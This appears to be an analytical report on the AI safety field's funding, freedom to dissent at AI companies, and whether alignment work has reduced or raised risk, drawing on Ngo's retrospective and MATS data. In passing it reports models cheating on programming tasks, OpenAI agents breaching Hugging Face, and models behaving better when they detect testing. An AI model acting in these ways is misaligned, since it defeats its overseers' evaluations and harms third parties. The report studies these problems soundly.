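Lewars proposes testing for excessive concentration by asking whether another funder could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew. On the bulletin's figures, the other 12 funders expect to give $852 million in 2026. To replace Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, they would have to multiply their giving by 2.2. In 2025, the other funders would have had to multiply theirs by 3.6. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. If each of the 12 gave 25% more in 2026, the field would still lose $787 million, or 42% of its expected funding.

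The effect on a single organisation could be worse. Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year, gets $7 million from Coefficient Giving, and has $3.5 million in reserve. If that grant ended and the group made no cuts, it would run out of money in six months. Manifund's largest grants are $500,000, so it would take 14 of them to replace the lost funding. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that makes grants of up to $15 million, could replace it alone, but it doesn't reply to most proposals. The group would probably have to start dismissing staff before it knew whether it would get other funding.

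A much smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026. It had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million, mainly for existing applicants, and Lightcone Commons imported their applications. This was good coordination and, unusually, it was documented. But most of the decline in grants came before the closure, and nobody appears to have traced the people the fund would once have supported.

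More funders would make the field less fragile, but would also make it easier for harmful projects to get money. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 40% chance of rejecting a good project. With three funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one funds the harmful project rises to 14%, and the chance that all three reject the good one falls to 6%. Lewars discusses this risk, known as the unilateralist's curse, and concludes that the field needs a few large professional funders who share information.

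In 2026, SFF asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Two of the nine, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, seek grants for their own work, so they may have been judging competitors.

### Freedom to disagree

Variety among funders and organisations is of little use if people are afraid to say what they think. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

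The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing.

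*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times, adds to both accounts. In September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, revealed less of its reasoning than earlier ones. OpenAI began looking for a leak, and Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood, as the suspect. They asked to see the researchers' Signal messages to him and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside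 the company.

OpenAI's fuller statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes but doesn't explain it, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The people who push hardest for outside scrutiny also tend to have the most contact with outsiders, so a genuine leak inquiry and a purge of critics could easily have led to the same three people.

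OpenAI had tolerated their criticism for a while. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that in 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed the company's account too.

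A single case can show that something happens, but not how often. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 20 of whom criticise it openly, and it dismisses three people in a year, all of them critics. If it had picked the three at random, the chance of that would be less than 1%. But if a single inquiry into one group of colleagues led to all three dismissals, they are closer to one event than three, and the chance of one random dismissal falling on a critic is 20%. To draw any conclusion about the field, an auditor would need records of dismissals over several years from many organisations, including dismissals of people who had never complained.

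The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups, but he is a party to the dispute. An anonymous annual survey at every major AI company would provide better evidence. It should ask about concerns that people kept to themselves, because a fall in reported concerns could mean either fewer problems or more fear of reporting them.

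Funders can discourage dissent too. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and contrary to its values. A funder is entitled to do this, but other grantees may become more cautious if they don't know which statements could lose them funding.

Outsiders' access to AI companies is easier to check than people's fear. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", although employees should not share some information with them, such as model architectures. OpenAI has run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR says the company redacted some of the findings. An auditor could record which evaluators each company lets in, what they can see and how much of their findings they can publish.

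The evaluators' independence from one another also matters. In the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid models whose reasoning is harder to see. Balesni sent it to about two dozen colleagues at OpenAI, helped write a similar proposal, and says he shared the second one with Greenblatt after getting permission to discuss it. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face breach, and later hired him. Ideas moved quickly between organisations, as they should in a well-coordinated field. But these ties also meant that, within a few months, Greenblatt was proposing industry policy, helping to investigate OpenAI and, by Balesni's account, under suspicion in its leak inquiry.

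## Judgements of whether the field has reduced risk

The results measured so far count in the field's favour only if the field's work makes a catastrophe less likely. If a fellowship adds five careers and each lowers the risk from AI by a tiny amount *v*, the fellowship lowers the risk by 5*v*. But if these people on balance bring dangerous AI closer, *v* is negative, and a fellowship that added ten careers instead of five would do twice the harm. In that case, cheaper courses, faster placements and closer coordination would also increase the harm.

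Yonatan Cale raised this possibility in 2023 as an objection to counting contributors. Since then several insiders have argued that *v* may have been negative for much of the field's history. Even if they are right, *v* could still be positive for the next graduate, because a handful of people who helped start AI companies could make the field's whole record bad even if almost everybody else did some good.

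### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and has since left both, makes the most detailed argument that the field backfired. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) starts from the field's plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities and argues that the field did the opposite.

His first premise is that alignment researchers did much of the work behind today's AI systems:

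- At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build larger language models, partly because alignment researchers needed more capable models to study, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Amodei, Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers also developed RLHF for language models. Several more joined WebGPT, a project to let a model look things up online, which they hoped would make models more honest. A former colleague described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
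- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously, and in 2020 helped start Gopher, the company's first large one. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to fail, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."
- Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, presented its first paper as alignment research. The paper was about making a general assistant helpful, honest and harmless, but Anthropic had to build the assistant first.

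The second premise is that "alignment research" gradually lost any definite meaning. Christiano's early theory tried to solve the alignment problem directly. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards testing such theories, and Amodei's larger models were supposed to help with work like RLHF. Each step had an argument behind it, but by the third, the work done in the name of safety was what a company interested only in capabilities would have done. Ngo sees the same pattern in current projects to automate alignment research, because an AI system that is good at alignment research will also be good at other AI research.

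The third premise is that the leading companies grew while presenting themselves as committed to safety. People worried about AI risk gave these companies staff and credibility, and rarely criticised them in public. Ngo counts himself among these people. He recently found that he had downvoted a post on the subject years ago, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals can't be trusted with great power, but not that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work out such large effects. So if all three premises are true, they are a reason to give less weight to the field's own opinion that *v* is positive, but they don't show that it is negative.

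### Would it have happened anyway?

Few of the replies dispute the history. They mostly dispute how much difference it made.

Christiano has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT, because training the model on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Ngo counters with OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters, and Ngo accepted that allowing for this could make the advantage much smaller. He also cites Sydney, Microsoft's erratic 2023 chatbot, which he says had no RLHF. This example is suggestive, but Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

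One reader argued that unrelated organisations were already scaling up AI by 2012, and that the safety community brought progress forward by two to four years at most. Ngo answers that the rivals who would supposedly have built a chatbot anyway were mostly alignment researchers too. Such researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022, including an early version of Claude that Anthropic chose not to release.

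Suppose three such teams can each produce a chatbot this year, and nobody else could for three years. If any one team gave up, the chatbot would still arrive this year, so each can truthfully say that its own work made no difference. But if all three gave up, the chatbot would arrive three years later. Adding up the harm each team did on its own would therefore understate the total.

Some defenders of the field think that accelerating AI was itself beneficial. If AI becomes dangerous sooner, developers will have less computing power when it does, so the dangerous stage should last longer. Suppose this stage would have begun in ten years and lasted one year without the field, but begins in seven years and lasts two with it. There are then three fewer years before the dangerous stage and one more year during it, when researchers can study dangerous systems and politicians can see them. Acceleration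 helps only if that extra year is worth more than the three lost.

Ngo objects that the early success of chatbots also drew enormous investment into chips, so computing power did not stay scarce. Many people in the field now expect AI to improve very quickly through better software alone, which a shortage of chips might not prevent. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disagrees with much of the retrospective, thinks these arguments for acceleration look bad or half-baked in hindsight. Another reader replied that even a takeoff driven by software would be slower with fewer chips. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the extra time is worth the years lost to acceleration.

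### Benefits and restraint

Marks mainly objects that Ngo treats the benefits of alignment research as close to zero. Today's models reason largely in text that people can read, mostly don't do the damage they could, and are somewhat useful on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Marks thinks all of this could easily have been worse. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

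Some of these benefits come from the same decision as the harm. Models reason in readable text because companies built them out of language models. If the field deserves blame for bringing language models forward, it also deserves some credit for the readable reasoning, but it deserves neither if language models were inevitable. One reader accused defenders of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they claim that the good effects happened only because of their work and the bad ones would have happened anyway. Critics can make the reverse mistake by blaming the field for the harm while treating the benefits as inevitable.

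Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group ACS, argues that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, a problem that bears directly on infrastructure. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem. The ideas looked likely to advance capabilities, so the group didn't write them up and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff, though its funding has since improved.

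If so, a funder who judges grantees by their papers, users or fame will tend to favour those who publish everything. Rewarding restraint is hard because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One reader suggested posting a cryptographic hash of each unpublished idea and revealing the idea later. Another reader had considered this but decided that writing up an idea well enough to prove anything took too much effort.

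### Doubts among insiders

Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, came to a similar worry through running an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related subjects. It opened the office in August 2021. Between 500 and 600 people used it, and it cost about $110,000 a month plus staff time. The office was a success by the usual measures, but in January 2023 Lightcone told users that the office would close.

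*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the internal messages that explain why the offices closed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that the office was valuable only if the community it served was roughly on track, and that he had come to doubt that it was. He worried that much field-building, including much of his own work, was "net-negative for the world". He thought that RLHF had made AI easier to sell, that people worried about AI were responsible for a substantial part of its progress, and that hearing about the dangers seemed to make people keener to build it. The collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, further reduced his trust.

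Habryka also gave a reason to discount his own view. The community around him had become more professional and less to his taste, and he knew that people often invent grand reasons for disliking such changes. His colleague Ben Pace, who supported the closure, interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based at the office and 13 other users. Pace learned of benefits he hadn't known about and became more hopeful about building something similar. The interviews could show whether the office helped its users, but not whether that help was good for the world.

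One reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* couldn't see what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023. The question is fair because the office could only affect what its users did next. Another reader noticed that two people arguing about how much of the field did useful work seemed to have different groups in mind. If "the field" includes everyone who joined Anthropic for safety reasons, far more of its effort has gone into capabilities than if it means independent researchers. Habryka has since said that field-building has plausibly, but not obviously, been strongly net negative. He argues that anyone who blames it for the AI companies must also credit it with a community that warned about the danger for years.

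For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by FAR.AI, McLean interviewed a wider group of 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them partly at random, but also for seniority, variety of background and opinion, and how easily he could reach them. All of them took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, which is a serious gap because many of the interviewees criticised MIRI.

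When asked about the movement's mistakes, nine respondents mentioned too much reliance on abstract argument and eight said the movement was too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said of the community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have been good overall, because ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI.

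Five of the 17 experts (29%) expressed regret about the companies, but this is a minimum because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. Some of the criticisms also conflict. Four people thought that some advocates were too extreme, while another thought the movement was too afraid of dramatic language.

Two of the 17, Ngo and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, have since reached very different conclusions. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough to keep AI under control. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. A fall in the estimated risk isn't evidence that the field caused it, since someone could become more optimistic by learning that the problem was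 always easier than it looked.

### Graduates who work on capabilities

Training programmes could do harm more directly, by preparing people who then make AI more powerful. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS lists this among several criticisms of rapid growth that it considers real and important.

In the 2024 MATS survey, only 1.4% of the alumni who replied were working on capabilities, and those working on alignment outnumbered them by about 56 to 1. MATS has since reported a ratio of 8 to 1, based on tracking alumni's careers over time. The ratios may differ because more alumni move into capabilities as the years pass, or because those who had already done so were less likely to answer the survey. The newer figure is better in either case.

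A defender of MATS argued that the program would help even if it sent equal numbers of people into capabilities and safety research. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would lower the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1.

The ratio is a reasonable measure if the speed of AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. Suppose that dangerous AI is 100,000 researcher-years away. The original 10,000 researchers would get there in ten years, by which time the 1,000 safety researchers would have done 10,000 years of work. With the new recruits, dangerous AI would arrive in about nine and a half years, but safety researchers would have done nearly 14,300 years of work by then, so the field would be better prepared despite having six months less.

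That assumes all the recruits are as productive as existing researchers. If the 500 who go into capabilities are each ten times as productive as the average capabilities researcher, dangerous AI arrives in under seven years and the gain disappears. If the safety recruits are beginners who do only a fifth as much as existing safety researchers, the capabilities recruits would need to be only twice as productive as their colleagues to cancel the benefit.

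At 8 to 1, MATS has much more room for error. With equally good safety recruits, those who went into capabilities would have to be 80 times as productive as their colleagues for the program to do harm overall. That sounds absurd for a typical graduate, but Ngo claims that people able to think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever people outside the field. If that were true of MATS's alumni, its record could be harmful even at 8 to 1. But Ngo's examples are people who led major projects or founded companies, and very few graduates will do either. An auditor should therefore look closely at the most influential graduates in both safety and capabilities rather than rely on the ratio.

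Whether a programme improves the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers depends on the existing ratio. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* guessed that there were about 300 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, counting everyone in machine learning (100,000 people or more) as a capabilities researcher. At that ratio, a programme could send nearly 300 people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety and still improve the ratio. But most of the people counted had little to do with the most powerful models, so it would be more sensible to compare safety researchers with the capabilities staff of the leading companies.

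Job titles can also mislead, because a graduate whose safety research makes a chatbot easier to sell may be contributing to both safety and capabilities. If half of MATS's safety alumni should be counted as capabilities researchers, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would fall from 8:1 to 4:5. This would still pass the test if recruits were equally productive, even though more alumni would be working on capabilities than on safety.

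If an AI company would have hired an equally good engineer anyway, a graduate who takes the job has sped the company up very little. A programme that uses this argument to excuse its graduates who work on capabilities must also discount the good done by its safety graduates for the same reason.

### Direct signs of success

An auditor could look for improvements in the world and try to trace them to the field, rather than asking insiders whether it has reduced risk.

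Company policies are a good place to start looking for the field's influence. Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. Both require stronger precautions as models become more capable. METR, which promoted such policies early on, began as a project inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, so Christiano, whose work on RLHF Ngo criticises, also deserves some credit for them. However, Anthropic weakened its commitments in 2026, and a policy is strong evidence of influence only if the company keeps it when doing so is expensive.

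An auditor trying to connect such a policy to infrastructure would need to find out who drafted it, how they entered the field and what the company would have done without them. Comparing companies that employ many people from the field with those that employ few would help a little, but companies that already care about safety are more likely to hire such people.

Detailed recollections can be better evidence. In a comment under Ngo's retrospective, someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the company steered researchers away from discussing existential risk and suggested that they compare such fears to science fiction. The commenter also recalls that it took months of internal campaigning to relax this practice, and mentions some of the people who helped. Colleagues could confirm or dispute each of these details.

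Much of the evidence about the field's influence on laws is public. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. An auditor could compare the drafts and ask legislators where particular clauses came from. Some legislators might have acted anyway, given how worried the public is about AI. SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any outside test, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

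It is easy to find early predictions that came true and overlook those that didn't. In 2016 Amodei and others warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Recent models have done this, for example by cheating on programming tasks. But an auditor has to count the failed predictions too. Ngo thinks that Christiano was right to expect gradual progress and Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a sudden leap, while Amodei and the alignment researcher Jan Leike expected human-level AI by now. Even a correct prediction reduces risk only if somebody uses it, so the auditor would also need to show that a company fixed a problem sooner because of the warning.

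Rates of misbehaviour in current models seem the most direct sign of whether the field has reduced risk, and companies could test whether the field's work lowers them. A company could train two copies of a model, one with a technique from an independent lab or fellowship project and one without, and count how often each copy breaks its instructions. This would measure the technique's effect, but the company might have invented something similar itself. Companies have strong reasons to develop such techniques, because customers don't want a model that misbehaves.

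The problem can also grow while the rate falls. If the rate drops from 1% to 0.1% while the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, incidents increase tenfold. More capable models can also do more damage per incident, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. And a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

### What "10% to 20% done" rests on

One way to combine all this evidence is to estimate how much of the problem researchers have solved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) offers a guess that alignment is about 10% to 20% done. It compares the effort so far with the effort other hard problems required, then reviews recent research to judge the field's progress.

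AI models made the effort estimates. Claude estimated that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, including the development of thermodynamics and boiler inspection. It estimated more than three million for the Apollo moon programme and the rocketry that led up to it. For alignment, estimates from Claude and ChatGPT ranged from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of roughly 10,000. The two models sometimes gave ranges that didn't overlap, and the author couldn't find a clear reason. Most of the estimates also started from the field's 2025 headcount, so they depend on its guesses about staff numbers and about who counts as part of the field.

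| If alignment takes as much work as | Total person-years | Share done after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 33–67% |
| Apollo and earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | about 0.3% |
| The 10–20% guess implies | 50,000–100,000 | 10–20% |

The effort figures are therefore consistent with almost any answer. The 10% to 20% estimate comes from the author's judgement that the field looks further along than rocketry did after similar effort, but less far along than steam-engine safety. Applied to the full range for work done so far, the same guess would imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

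It also assumes that progress accumulates with effort. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* considers a different comparison, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If alignment also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, most of the work so far may contribute very little. The author finds this somewhat implausible, because safety in most industries comes from many layers of precautions, but can't rule it out.

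Even if the 15% figure were reliable, it would still be unclear how much of that progress came from the infrastructure, since companies might have made most of it for commercial reasons. Being 15% done also doesn't mean that the risk is 15% lower, because a partial solution may not reduce the risk at all.

### How other fields grew

History can also help with the narrower question of whether field-building methods work. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser published case studies for Open Philanthropy on the growth of young fields, including bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the US conservative legal movement. He found that the obvious methods, such as funding conferences, courses, professorships and student clubs, often work.

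"Work" here mostly means that the field grew, and AI safety has clearly grown. Muehlhauser's two cautionary cases are more useful for judging its direction. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology won wide media attention before they had produced much science. This irritated scientists in neighbouring fields and made it harder for either subject to become respectable. AI safety has had almost the opposite experience, at least in machine learning, and has moved so close to that field that its critics now have trouble telling the two apart.

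The conservative legal movement offers a closer parallel. Steven Teles's history of the movement describes how its first public-interest law firms depended on business donors and achieved little, partly because what the donors wanted often differed from the movement's principles. Later firms deliberately kept more distance from business and did better. This supports the McLean interviewees who thought AI safety was too close to the leading companies. But the legal movement's supporters could see which cases it won and which judges it helped to appoint, an advantage that AI safety lacks.

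One of Ngo's readers suggested copying the campaign against nuclear power, which helped to turn governments and investors towards renewable energy. The campaign's influence was impressive, but influence alone is a poor measure of success. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal, so the campaigners there got what they wanted but may have made the air dirtier and the climate warmer.
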